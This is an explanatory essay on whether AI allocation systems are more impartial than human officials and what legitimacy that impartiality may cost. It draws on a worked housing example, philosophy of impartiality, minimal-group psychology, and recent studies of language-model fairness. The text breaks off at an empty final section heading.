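# Legitimacy costs when an AI decision is more impartial than the people it serves

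## What impartiality, favouritism and legitimacy mean here

Employers, lenders, schools and housing offices now use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets something that many people want. Human decision makers often favour members of their own group. A system that ignores group membership removes that advantage, and the people who used to benefit may see the result as unfair and refuse to accept it. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each studied part of this problem, but they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

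### Ten flats

A housing office has ten flats to let and 100 equally needy households on its list. Sixty belong to group A and forty to group B. The groups could be two religions or two ends of a town. The housing officer belongs to group A and gives A eight of the flats. An AI system that ignores the groups gives A six.

| | Officer | Impartial system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flats for A (60 households) | 8 | 6 | −2 |
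| Flats for B (40 households) | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Chance of a flat, A household | 13.3% | 10% | −3.3 points |
| Chance of a flat, B household | 5% | 10% | +5 points |

The system moves two flats from group A to group B. An A household's chance of getting a flat falls by a quarter, while a B household's chance doubles. The gain per household is larger than the loss because the two flats are spread over forty households instead of sixty. But group A is the majority, so if every household voted for whichever gave it better odds, the officer would beat the system by sixty to forty. Ninety households go without a flat either way. Under the system, thirty-six of them are in group B, even though it treats that group better than the officer did.

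Since need is equal, the obvious impartial method is to draw lots, which produces a split of six and four only on average. A fair draw would give A eight flats or more about 15% of the time, so a household that sees eight flats go to A cannot tell from that one round whether anyone favoured A. It has to judge by the procedure, or by what it believes about the procedure.

### Impartiality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Impartiality* (2002) starts from an analysis by the philosopher Bernard Gert. On his account, a person is impartial toward a group in some respect if their actions in that respect don't depend on which members of the group gain or lose. A claim that someone is impartial is therefore incomplete unless it specifies toward whom and in what respect. A professor on a hiring committee can be impartial between the candidates and between her own five children, while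 openly preferring her children to everyone else's. Likewise, the housing officer may be impartial among the sixty A households, and between men and women in both groups, but still be partial between A and B.

In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Hooker points out that Gert's account, taken literally, makes a firm partial if it pays its more productive workers more, because the firm is influenced by who benefits. We wouldn't normally call that partial. Hooker proposes that applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions the rule makes relevant. If the housing office had a rule that put disabled applicants first, a system that followed it would be impartial on Hooker's account but not on a strict reading of Gert's. The two accounts agree in the case of the flats, where need is equal, that impartiality means giving no one extra weight because of who they are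 or which group they belong to.

Rules can themselves be partial, though. Hooker imagines a man who campaigns for a code of rules because it will benefit his own sub-group, and who then applies the code with perfect impartiality. A housing rule that awarded points for having grandparents born in the district could send eight flats to A without anyone looking at a household's group. Software can be partial in the same way. Computer scientists call leaving attributes such as race or gender out of the data "fairness through unawareness", and Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria*, note that it often fails to prevent discrimination because other variables carry the same information. A postcode, for example, may reveal a household's group. So hiding the labels A and B from a system does not establish that the system is impartial. The system in the example is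 impartial in the fuller sense that neither its rule nor its use of the rule favours either group.

### In-group favouritism

An in-group is a group a person belongs to, and an out-group is one they don't belong to. In-group favouritism means giving members of one's own group more than outsiders in the same position. The officer's eight flats are an example.

Favouritism takes very little to produce. Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel set out to find the least that would make people favour their own side. He and his collaborators planned to start with groups so meaningless that no favouritism would appear, then add features until it did. In the experiments reported in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971), favouritism appeared before they had added any. Schoolboys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen or said whether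 they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenter then privately told each boy which group he was in, supposedly based on his answer but really at random. These were minimal groups, which had no past and never met. Each boy then divided money between anonymous members of the two groups by choosing from a grid of paired amounts, none of which went to himself.

Participants tended to favour their own group. As Otten recounts in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact* (2016), they also cared a good deal about fairness, and many choices were close to equal. But some participants accepted less money for their own group to stay further ahead of the other, choosing 11 points for the in-group and 9 for the out-group over 12 and 11.

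Psychologists still argue over what the result means. Participants may favour fellow members because they expect the same in return, which would make the bias partly self-interested. Otten also reports that the bias becomes unreliable when people hand out punishments instead of rewards, although Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, describe the evidence for that difference as mixed. They also cite a 2025 study that found favouritism in all twenty countries it covered, though its strength varied between them. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, question whether the effect needs groups at all. In seven experiments with more than 1,400 people, they removed the groups and had participants make decisions about dividing money with regard to one other person, whose dot estimate, choice of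 painting or coin flip either matched theirs or differed. In the experiments that measured the gap in money, people who matched the participant received 43.1% more than people who differed. Some of what looks like loyalty to a group may be a simpler preference for people who resemble oneself.

On either reading, the housing officer can prefer A without hating B and without any history of conflict between them. Grimalda, Murtin and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Outbreak of COVID-19 ... Increase In-Group Bias in the United States?*, had Americans play a game in which they could entrust part of $10 to a stranger whose ethnic group they knew. On average, people sent about 18 cents more to their own group than to others in 2017, and about 10 cents more in 2020. An officer who gives A eight flats when six would be impartial shows a much heavier bias, so the example should not be taken as typical.

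### Special obligations

Some preferential treatment looks more like a duty than a bias. A special obligation is a duty owed to particular people because of a relationship or a past act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Special Obligations* contrasts it with natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone. For example, anyone who knows that a stranger's drink has been poisoned must warn the stranger. But if I have promised to remind a friend that she has given up alcohol for Lent, the duty is mine because I made the promise, even if she is no worthier or needier than anyone else. Outsiders can object that such duties give other people more than them merely for having the right connections.

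Ordinary morality recognises duties of partiality to family, friends and fellow citizens, so shared membership can sometimes create such a duty, but the taste for Klee that the officer shares with group A presumably does not. The flats also don't belong to the officer, and Hooker, following the philosopher John Cottingham, confines the duty of partiality to a person's own resources. A civil servant who awards a contract to a friend is giving away something held in trust. On this view, an officer with a daughter on the list owes her a great deal as a parent, but has no duty to give her one of the flats.

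Philosophers disagree about how much partiality is permissible. The households may disagree about it too, and that matters for whether they accept the allocation. An A household that sees the two extra flats as a lucky perk will be sorry to lose them, but one that thinks the officer had a duty to look after A will feel wronged by the impartial allocation.

### Fair shares and fair procedures

Three judgements about the allocation are easy to confuse. Outcome favourability is how good the decision is for the person judging it, such as whether their household got a flat. Distributive justice is the fairness of who gets what, and an A household without a flat can still think that six and four was a fair division. Procedural justice is the fairness of how the decision was made. In practice, these judgements influence each other. Morse and colleagues cite work by Wang and others (2020) in which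 people whom an algorithm had judged favourably rated it as fairer.

Most research on procedural justice draws on six rules that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal set out in 1980 to describe what people look for when they judge a procedure. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) read the bias rule as barring self-interest, and the representation rule as requiring that the interests of all concerned parties be represented in the process. The rules apply to the flats roughly as follows.

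| Rule | What it requires | Officer | Impartial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment for every household, every time | Fails | Meets it |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or prejudice in the decision | Fails | Meets it |
| Accuracy | Correct and sufficient information | Depends on the files | Depends on the data |
| Correctability | A way to find and reverse mistakes | Depends on appeals | Depends on appeals and overrides |
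| Representation | A place in the process for the concerns of everyone affected | Partial, and better for A | Fails unless the office provides for it |
| Ethicality | Conformity with accepted moral standards | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |

(An override is a human's replacement of an algorithm's decision with their own.)

The system does well on the first two rows, but it can fail on representation even if its arithmetic is correct. Suppose the office bought the system, an engineer chose the variables, and nobody consulted the households. Some in group A think that long residence should count for something, and some in group B think the same of the years in which the officer passed them over. Neither group had a way to get its view considered when the rule was made, and excluding both equally doesn't fix that. The officer was biased, but people could at least make their case to him,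 even if A found it easier to get a hearing. Someone can therefore call the impartial system procedurally unfair without having misunderstood it or wanting A to win.

A decision can also meet a rule without being seen to meet it. Morse and colleagues tested this with a vignette experiment, in which people judge a described case with nothing real at stake. They asked 575 full-time employees in the United States to imagine looking for a job at a company that used a hiring algorithm. One version of the algorithm was blind to demographic characteristics. Two others met statistical standards: demographic parity, under which predictions do not depend on group, and equal opportunity, under which the algorithm correctly picks out good candidates at the same rate in every group. A control version had no fairness standard. Participants rated the blind algorithm as procedurally fairer than the control,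 but did not rate the two statistical versions as fairer. In earlier theoretical work, Morse and others had predicted nearly the reverse, ranking blindness as the weakest signal of a fair procedure. People seem to credit the kind of impartiality they can picture, even though a postcode can stand in for the characteristics a blind algorithm ignores. Nobody in the study stood to lose an advantage they already had, so it does not show how a group in A's position would react.

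### Legitimacy and its cost

"Legitimate" also has two senses. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision maker is entitled to decide and should be obeyed. The sociologist Max Weber used the word this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls it the descriptive concept. Weber thought it mattered because people behave more steadily when they believe in an order than when they follow it from self-interest or habit. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision maker is entitled to decide, whatever people believe. Philosophers disagree about where that entitlement comes from. John Locke thought it came from consent, while Joseph Raz argued that it depends on whether people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following the authority than by judging for themselves.

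Legitimacy in either sense is different from approval of the result. A household can be bitterly disappointed by a decision and still think the office had the right to make it. Normative legitimacy is also different from justice. John Rawls held that it demands less, so an institution can be legitimate but unjust.

An authority can have legitimacy in either sense without the other. Group A may accept the officer as the rightful judge of who gets a flat, although he abuses a public trust. Group A may also see the system as an intruder, even if it has a sound legal basis and an impartial rule. People's beliefs about legitimacy can still be evidence of whether an institution is in fact legitimate. The encyclopedia cites Tommie Shelby's observation that oppressed minorities often see institutions as lacking legitimacy because they rightly see the social order as unjust. Group B's distrust of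 the officer is likewise a response to real injustice.

A legitimacy cost is the acceptance, trust or compliance lost because a decision was impartial. It is a loss of perceived legitimacy, or of the behaviour that goes with it (fair procedures tend to make people readier to comply), and does not by itself show that the decision maker lacked the right to decide. Suppose 54 of the 60 households in group A would accept the officer's allocation but only 42 would accept the system's, while in group B acceptance rises from 10 households to 30. Acceptance falls by 12 households in group A, but total acceptance rises from 64 to 72. Both figures are useful because the total alone hides an angry minority in group A, and the loss in group A alone makes the change look like a failure.

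Even the 12 may be too high, because the switch from officer to system changed both the bias and the kind of decision maker. Some A households might have rejected any machine's allocation, even one that gave them eight flats. Such households would be showing algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm even when the algorithm does as well or better. Refusals for this reason do not belong in the legitimacy cost, because they have nothing to do with impartiality. A cleaner test would compare a biased officer with an impartial officer, or a biased system with an impartial one.

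## How far AI decisions are more impartial than human ones

A system's impartiality can reduce its acceptance only if the system is more impartial than the person it replaces. The housing example assumed that it was. Some real systems come close to ignoring who people are, while others reproduce the favouritism of the people they learned from. The difference in impartiality also depends on how much people favour their own group, which researchers have measured fairly well.

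### How much people favour their own

Experimenters often measure favouritism with economic games, in which participants decide how much money to give to someone else or risk on them. Across the published studies, people cooperate more with in-group members than with outsiders by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32), a small to medium effect. This means that a person dealing with an in-group member will be more cooperative than a person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism. The effect is larger (d = 0.42) in games where the players' earnings depend on each other's choices, and smaller (d = 0.19) where one person hands out money and the recipients can do nothing in return, a situation closer to a housing officer's job.

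The same studies suggest that people are generous to insiders rather than hostile to outsiders. But with only ten flats to let, group B still loses out, because every extra flat for A leaves one fewer for B.

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports how almost 64,000 people in 60 countries would divide a hypothetical $1,000 between two recipients with the same standard of living. One recipient was a random stranger from the respondent's country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. Another question paired a compatriot with a stranger from anywhere in the world. On average, people gave about 63% to the recipient who was closer to them. They favoured relatives most in 55 of the 60 countries, and divided the money much more evenly when the closer recipient only shared their religion or ethnicity. The stranger's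 average share ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports that people also favour compatriots in games of cooperation.

By this measure, the housing officer is partial, but not abnormally so. He gave an A household a 13.3% chance and a B household a 5% chance, which is a split of 73 to 27.

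But decisions varied widely around the average. Half of the decisions in the survey were equal splits, which an impartial system would leave unchanged, and 15% gave everything to the closer person. The respondents also weren't accountable to anyone for their choices, and the money was hypothetical. Cappelen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that favouritism is about as strong with hypothetical stakes as with real ones, but officials who follow written rules and face audits may have less room for it than survey respondents.

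### Reporting a friend

People favour friends and relatives most, so cases involving personal ties are a good way to test whether AI is more impartial. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses the whistleblower's dilemma, in which someone witnesses a crime and must choose between reporting it and protecting the culprit. The study varied the seriousness of the crime over four levels (for fraud, from padding a travel claim by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000) and the culprit's relationship to the witness (stranger, acquaintance, friend or family member). Six language models answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would. With three types of crime and several wordings, this came to 1,296 prompts.

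The models nearly always judged that a witness should report the culprit. Every model's median reporting rate was above 0.9, where 1 would mean reporting in every case, and the models' own decisions stayed close to that. Their predictions of what people do averaged about 0.5 and shifted toward loyalty as the relationship between culprit and witness got closer. In one case, the witness's best friend had burgled a home. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right, since personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act, but predicted that people would keep quiet out of loyalty. However, the models also tended to report relatives less often than strangers.

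This shows that the models are more impartial than they predict people to be. The study has little human data on whether they are more impartial than people actually are. Four annotators from the research team judged 80 of the cases. The models' predictions put those cases in much the same order as the annotators did, with an average gap of about 0.25 in the reporting rate. But the annotators judged whether someone *should* report each crime, not whether people do. If they took the question literally, their judgments of what is right may favor loyalty more than the models' do, but four people are too few to establish that.

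A model also gives up nothing by saying that it would report a friend, because it has no friendships to lose. How often it says so depends on how its developers trained it. Across four versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed in size and in the last stage of training, the share of cases in which the model said it would report ranged from 53% to 99%. One version reversed the gap between what the model judged right and what it predicted people would do. It judged reporting right only 58% of the time but predicted that people would report 75% of the time.

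A questionnaire allows a more direct comparison with people. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested models on statements that lay people had also rated, some of them about impartial beneficence, the idea that we should help others equally regardless of how close they are to us. Most models endorsed this idea far more strongly than the lay sample did, although larger models came closer to people than smaller ones. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found the opposite trend on a broader set of moral values, with more capable models differing more from a nationally representative human sample. It is therefore unclear whether the gap will shrink or grow as models improve. A model that agrees with statements about impartiality also may not be impartial when deciding who gets to rent a flat.

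### Stricter standards and more self-interest

Experiments on dividing goods come closer to what a housing office does. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same questions, in the same order, as an earlier experiment in which 150 people imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. In one question, the whole treasure is worth $236 to you and your share is worth $73. A quarter of $236 is $59, so the division meets a standard called proportionality, which means you get at least an equal share by your own valuation. Envy-freeness is stricter and requires that you wouldn't prefer any other pirate's share to your own. There are also looser standards, such as one that accepts a share that would become proportional with one more item.

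People and models ranked these standards in the same order, but most models required a division to meet a stricter standard before accepting it. When people could see everyone's shares, they accepted 86% of the divisions that were proportional or met one of two looser standards, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent model in the study, accepted 19%. Most models accepted envy-free divisions more often than people did.

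This strictness doesn't show that the models were impartial, because they were judging their own shares. Someone who rejects a share because another pirate did better may care about equality, or may just want more. The trading questions help distinguish these motives. In one version of the experiment, each participant knew what the other pirates' shares were worth to them and could propose a swap. When a swap would have left both pirates at least as well off, the models chose it more than 80% of the time and people less than half the time. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate and left them worse off, while a substantial fraction of people did. Three models (Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also showed partiality toward themselves, as they were more likely than people to choose swaps that benefited only them.

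An AI system that allocates housing has no share of its own to protect, so it matters how models divide resources among other people. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and three other models of its generation to find the fairest division in problems previously given to human subjects. People often chose the division that left everyone about equally well off. The models rarely did so, and tolerated larger inequalities. When a model was told that it was one of the recipients, its choices shifted, whereas people's choices did not change significantly when they took on that role. These models are now old, but the result suggests that a model's impartiality can depend on the role it is given.

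### Agents that belong to a group

Experiments that assign a model to a group provide the clearest evidence against the premise that AI decisions are more impartial than human ones. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) adapted the minimal group method to eighteen models. Chen sorted eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them divide points among one another for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. The favouritism score is the in-group member's points minus the outsider's, so 0 is an even split and 10 gives everything to the in-group member.

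In one set of tests, the agents had no history together and could not keep any points. The group name alone produced heavy favouritism in many models. The effect shrank when the agents could keep points for themselves, and what they had seen other agents do then mattered more. Chen tested this by replacing the ten real rounds with scripted ones.

| Favouritism score | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
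|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group name only, agent can't keep points | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Group name only, agent can keep points | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| After a script in which each group favours itself | 9.0 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| After a script in which the agent's group favours the other | −9.0 | −6.7 | −5.9 | −3.2 |

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe and have no standing loyalty to their group. The stronger models would favour an outsider who had been generous to them over an insider who had been stingy. Chen also treats the large scores in the first row as mostly an artefact of the task, partly because they change considerably with the wording. But an allocation system doesn't own the flats and loses nothing by letting them to either group, so the task in which agents can't keep points arguably models its position better. GPT-5.6 Terra does very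 badly on that task, while GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models split the points evenly.

That impartiality can depend on what a model has read. After reading a record in which each group looked after itself, Astra and Sonnet 5.5 gave most of what they shared to their own side, while Opus 5.5 hardly changed. Astra's score was only 0.2 when the record contained only its own past choices, but 5.0 when it contained only the choices of others. An agent like this could start out impartial and become partial after reading how its colleagues behave.

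Group identity also affects whom AI agents believe. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave agents personas and found that they accepted wrong answers more often from peers who resembled them. Telling the agents to judge arguments only on their merits reduced the bias, and deleting the persona descriptions removed it. Deletion worked because nothing else in the conversation revealed the peers' identities, whereas other details in a housing application usually reveal the applicant's.

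In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents favoured their own group when dividing points, but stopped when the researchers told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. This is mildly reassuring about how agents treat people in general, but the study doesn't show how they would choose between two groups of people.

In all three studies, the researchers gave the agent its own identity. A system that rents out flats belongs to neither A nor B unless someone assigns it to one of them, for example by having it negotiate for A's residents' association.

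### Learning from a biased officer

A system can learn to favour group A from the officer's files without belonging to the group. Suppose the office trains a system to predict which households the officer would choose. Need is equal, so only the group predicts his choices, and the system learns to score every A household at 13.3% and every B household at 5%. If it draws households at random in proportion to their scores, group A can expect eight of the ten flats, as it could under the officer. If it gives the flats to the ten households with the highest scores, all ten go to group A. This is worse for group B than the officer's own decisions, even though the predictions are as accurate as the data allow.

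Hiding a household's group from the system may not help much, since a postcode can reveal it. Suppose 54 of the 60 group A households live in the north of the town, along with 4 of the 40 group B households, and the system is given only the address. It will learn that northern households do better, and most of the advantage will still go to group A.

| How the flats are let | Expected flats for A | Expected flats for B |
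|---|---|---|
| Impartial lottery | 6 | 4 |
| Officer | 8 | 2 |
| System sees the group and draws in proportion to scores | 8 | 2 |
| System sees the group and takes the top ten scores | 10 | 0 |
| System sees the address and draws in proportion to scores | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| System sees the address and takes the top ten scores | 9.3 | 0.7 |

(Where scores tie, the system picks at random among the tied households.)

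This can happen even if nobody at the office wants A to win. In this example, the seemingly technical choice between drawing and ranking changes who gets two flats, as many as the officer's original bias affected.

Language models learn mainly from general text, which contains favouritism. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) examined sentences that people had written about their own groups and others in four large collections of web text that developers commonly use for training, and found significant bias in all four. In 44 of the models tested, bias in favour of the in-group was statistically indistinguishable from the human average. Models that had gone through instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, produced text with less hostility to out-groups but no less warmth toward in-groups. Since human favouritism seems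 to consist mainly of generosity to insiders, this training appears to leave the more important part of the bias in place.

Training a model on people's fairness judgements does not reliably solve the problem either. Han and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the answers of the 150 human participants. One improved on some questions, mainly by always giving the most common human answer, and the other lost over 40% of its accuracy on the trading questions. The researchers think the available dataset is too small for better results. Like letting flats to the top ten scorers, always giving the most common answer turns a majority tendency in the data into a uniform practice that no longer reflects the people who judged differently.

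### Where the premise holds

The claim that AI decisions are more impartial than human ones is safest when the system draws lots or applies a fixed rule, provided that nothing in the rule acts as a proxy for group membership. An outsider can inspect such a rule, and the system will apply it the same way to every household. People who divide things at their own discretion split them equally only about half the time.

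The recent language models Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 divide points evenly between arbitrary groups when nobody has shown them a partisan record. An office could easily break that condition by giving the model old case files as examples to follow. Chen did not test an allocator outside both groups, so the effect of such files is uncertain, but Astra's tendency to copy other agents is a reason for concern. The premise that AI decisions are more impartial than human ones fails for a system that learns to imitate a biased officer and for an agent told to act for one side.

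The gap in impartiality between people and AI systems also depends on which groups are involved. It is probably widest for family and friends, whom people favour most. A system has no relatives, so it treats an officer's daughter like any other applicant unless someone has written an exception for her or trained it on files in which officers' children did well. For religious and ethnic groups, the gap is likely to be smaller, and AI systems could even be less impartial than people. People favour these groups less than they favour family and friends, and a system that has learned from past decisions can infer membership from names and addresses. Chen's agents belonged to groups with names like Blue and Gold, which have no history of conflict that could appear in a model's training data, so an even split between them is weak evidence of an even split between two religions.

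None of these studies had an AI system and a human official allocate the same flats, jobs or school places to the same applicants. An office could test whether its own system is more impartial than its staff by giving both the same files twice, changing only the household's group and any details that reveal it, and counting how often each one's decisions change.

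## When people judge favouritism by a human decision maker to be right

People can resent an impartial decision even when a human makes it. Psychologists have often asked people to compare someone who favours a relative, a friend or a group with someone who doesn't. The answers depend heavily on the decision maker's position, and they give a baseline for judging reactions to AI systems.

### A cousin and a stranger

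In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) gave Americans recruited online stories about someone who helps another person, and asked them to rate how morally good the helper was. In one story, John helps a woman carry her furniture into a flat down the hall. She is either a stranger or a cousin he hasn't seen or spoken to in years. In the first study, which had 209 participants, John scored slightly higher for helping the stranger (6.27 out of 7) than for helping his cousin (6.07) when only one woman needed help. When both women were moving in and he helped one rather than the other, he scored higher for helping his cousin (5.35) than for helping the stranger (4.91).

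John has lost touch with this cousin, so even a weak family tie seems to create an obligation. Participants thought less of John for choosing the stranger, but his rating of 4.91 was still above the midpoint of the scale, so they didn't think he was a bad person.

A later study asked 305 participants to rate John's choice on a nine-point scale from completely violating an obligation to completely fulfilling one. He scored 6.27 for choosing his cousin and 5.20 for choosing the stranger. The same participants also rated versions in which he stayed home playing video games and helped nobody. They rated ignoring the cousin as worse than ignoring the stranger, but they rated helping the stranger instead of the cousin as much better than ignoring the cousin and helping nobody. Participants gave John credit for helping the stranger but took some of it away because he had passed over his cousin.

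The preference for helping kin when John had to choose appeared in all five studies. The extra credit for helping a stranger when nobody else needed help was significant in the first two studies and in the pooled results, but not in the later studies.

*In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (Hughes, 2017) found a similar penalty in both everyday and life-or-death scenarios. In the first three studies, participants rated impartial people and impartial acts as less moral than partial ones, because they inferred that someone who passes over a loved one has less capacity for empathy and compassion. But in the fourth study, participants accepted a breach of a relationship obligation as moral if there was a strong justification for it.

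In John's story, however, neither choice is strictly impartial. Someone who gave the cousin and the stranger equal weight would have no reason to prefer either, and might toss a coin. The story compares favouring a relative with favouring a stranger over a relative, so it may overstate how much people dislike impartiality itself. An allocation system that gives group A six flats out of ten does not favour group B in the way John favours the stranger.

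### Friends, spouses and presidents

*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) gave the impartial choice a stronger justification, because it helped more people. In one story, a woman who has won $2,000 can pay for her grandson's car repairs or buy mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. In another, a woman can spend the weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses after a flood. Participants rated the woman herself in the first of four studies, and in the others they rated someone who had given an opinion about what she should do. Between 63% and 85% of participants, depending on the study, thought she should help her family.

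In three of the four studies, participants rated the impartial person as no less moral than the partial one. This differs from what Hughes found, perhaps because helping more people served as the strong justification. But participants saw the impartial person as much less loyal (4.64 against 6.55 out of 7 in the first study). They also rated how good each person would be in four roles. The table shows how many points higher they rated the person who put family first, so a negative number means they preferred the impartial person.

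| Role | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +1.05 | +0.61 | +0.51 | +0.84 |
| Spouse | +1.19 | +0.70 | +0.79 | +0.97 |
| Boss | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.36 | +0.18 |
| Political leader | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.01 | −0.27 |

The differences for friend and spouse were statistically significant in every study. The difference for boss was significant only in the third study, and the difference for political leader only in the first two. An impartial person therefore loses standing as a friend or spouse, loses little or none as a boss, and may gain some as a political leader.

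The penalty also disappeared when participants had to decide what to do with money. In the second study, they could send up to 30 cents to the person they had read about, who could then return some of it. They sent about 18.5 cents whether that person was partial or impartial, and expected the impartial person to return more. In the third study, just over 70% of participants cooperated with each kind of person in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. People would rather not marry someone impartial, but they don't expect an impartial person to cheat them. (Whether they are harsher on AI advisers with similar views is a separate question.)

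### Leaders who divide things between groups

None of the people judging John wanted help with their own furniture, but the households on a housing list want the flats, and many belong to one of the groups the officer is choosing between.

Platow and colleagues (1995), in *Social Evaluations of Fair and Unfair Allocators in Interpersonal and Intergroup Situations*, expected people to prefer fair allocators when only individuals were involved. They predicted that this preference would shrink when an allocation involved two groups with little conflict between them, and reverse when the groups were in serious conflict. The first experiment, with 126 participants, used minimal groups, and the preference shrank. In the second, 82 participants judged allocators after a real confrontation between groups, and the preference reversed. In the third, with 128 participants, the allocator and the recipients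 all belonged to the out-group, and the preference neither shrank nor reversed. This suggests that people make an exception to valuing fairness when their own side has something to gain, rather than whenever groups are involved. If the same holds for the housing office, group A may approve of the officer because of the same allocation that makes group B think he is unfit for the job.

But members of a group do not all react in the same way. In *A Social Identity Analysis of Leadership Endorsement*, Platow and van Knippenberg (2001) measured how strongly 216 participants identified with their group, and described in-group leaders who were either very typical of the group or less typical and fairly similar to the out-group. These leaders favoured the in-group, favoured the out-group, or treated the two fairly.

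People who identified weakly with their group supported fair leaders more than unfair ones. People who identified strongly gave strong support to a leader typical of the group however that leader divided things, even in the out-group's favour. They strongly supported a less typical leader only if that leader favoured the in-group. Participants who reported more self-interest gave leaders less support overall, so loyalty to a leader was not just a hope of personal gain.

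This could change how an office interprets its own figures. In the earlier example, acceptance in group A fell from 54 households to 42. Suppose 20 of the group's 60 households identify strongly with it and 40 identify weakly.

| Group A households | Accept the officer's allocation | Accept the system's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong identifiers (20) | 18 | 6 |
| Weak identifiers (40) | 36 | 36 |
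| All (60) | 54 | 42 |

Acceptance falls from 90% to 30% in one third of the group and stays at 90% in the rest, so acceptance across the whole group falls from 90% to 70%. A reader who sees only the overall figure could mistake this for moderate, widespread discontent.

The housing officer belongs to one group but makes decisions for the whole town. Duck and Fielding (2003), in *Leaders and their treatment of subgroups*, studied this arrangement in an experiment where the leader of a larger group belonged to one of its two subgroups. Participants were most satisfied when a leader from their own subgroup favoured it, but they viewed such a leader positively even when the leader favoured the other subgroup. They also thought well of a leader from the other subgroup who unexpectedly favoured theirs. They objected only to a leader from the other subgroup who favoured that subgroup, whom they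 saw as less fair and more biased. This leader's behaviour also weakened their identification with the larger group.

So people can condemn an out-group leader for favouritism that they reward in their own leader. The subtitle of *Punishing an "Unfair" Leader* (2018), an experiment that included in-group favouritism in wages, similarly compares people to pragmatic politicians when they deal with their in-group and to prosecutors when they deal with an out-group. Duck and Fielding's result also means an officer from group A might be able to switch to an impartial split without losing much of A's goodwill. The officer's favouritism may be weakening group B's attachment to the town.

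Some people also expect authorities to treat groups unequally. Urbanska, Pehrson and Turner's *Authority Fairness for All?* pooled three experiments with 704 participants and found that people expected authorities to give less to lower-status out-groups than to out-groups of equal status. The effect was small (d = −0.23), and status did not affect how much say people expected these groups to have. People can expect an unequal outcome without approving of it, but a household that has always seen one group get most of the flats may take an impartial allocation as a break with normal practice and look for someone to blame.

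### Avoiding the appearance of bias

When people have to allocate something themselves, they often worry about looking biased. *Being biased against friends to appear unbiased* (Shaw, Choshen-Hillel and Caruso, 2018) reports eight studies in which participants imagined making decisions at work. In one scenario, a manager has $100 left for bonuses and can give it to Mark, an employee with slightly better reviews than his colleague Dan, or to neither of them.

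UCLA Anderson Review's *Being Biased against Friends to Appear Unbiased* reports that when Mark was the manager's friend, 89% of participants gave him the bonus if the decision would stay private, but only 61% did if everyone would hear about it. When he was just a colleague, 87% or 88% gave him the bonus, whether or not the decision would stay private.

The managers were right to worry about how the decision would look. Almost 200 other participants rated its fairness on a seven-point scale. When Mark had earned the bonus, paying it scored 5.54 if he was a colleague but 4.57 if he was a friend. Withholding it from the friend scored 5.13, so people thought withholding it was fairer than paying it. Fear of looking partial had biased the managers against friends, which is as partial as favouring them.

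In another of the studies, participants could hand the decision to an impartial third party. When the deserving employee was a friend, 45% did so, compared with 8% when he was a colleague. Some officials might also welcome an AI system that took over decisions that look suspicious even when they are correct.

Participants' choices also depended on who owned the thing being given away. In another scenario, a manager had a spare ticket to the musical *Hamilton* and could give it to a slightly more deserving friend or toss a coin between two employees. Participants gave the friend the ticket 58.5% of the time if the manager had bought it privately, but only 28% of the time if the office had paid. This fits Hooker's point about a person's own resources. The housing officer is like the manager whose office paid for the ticket.

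These results concern a manager's friends, and the people who judged the manager's fairness had no bonus at stake. Platow and colleagues found that judges accepted favouritism most when their own group was in conflict with another, and there was no such conflict between Mark and Dan.

### Leaders in the pandemic

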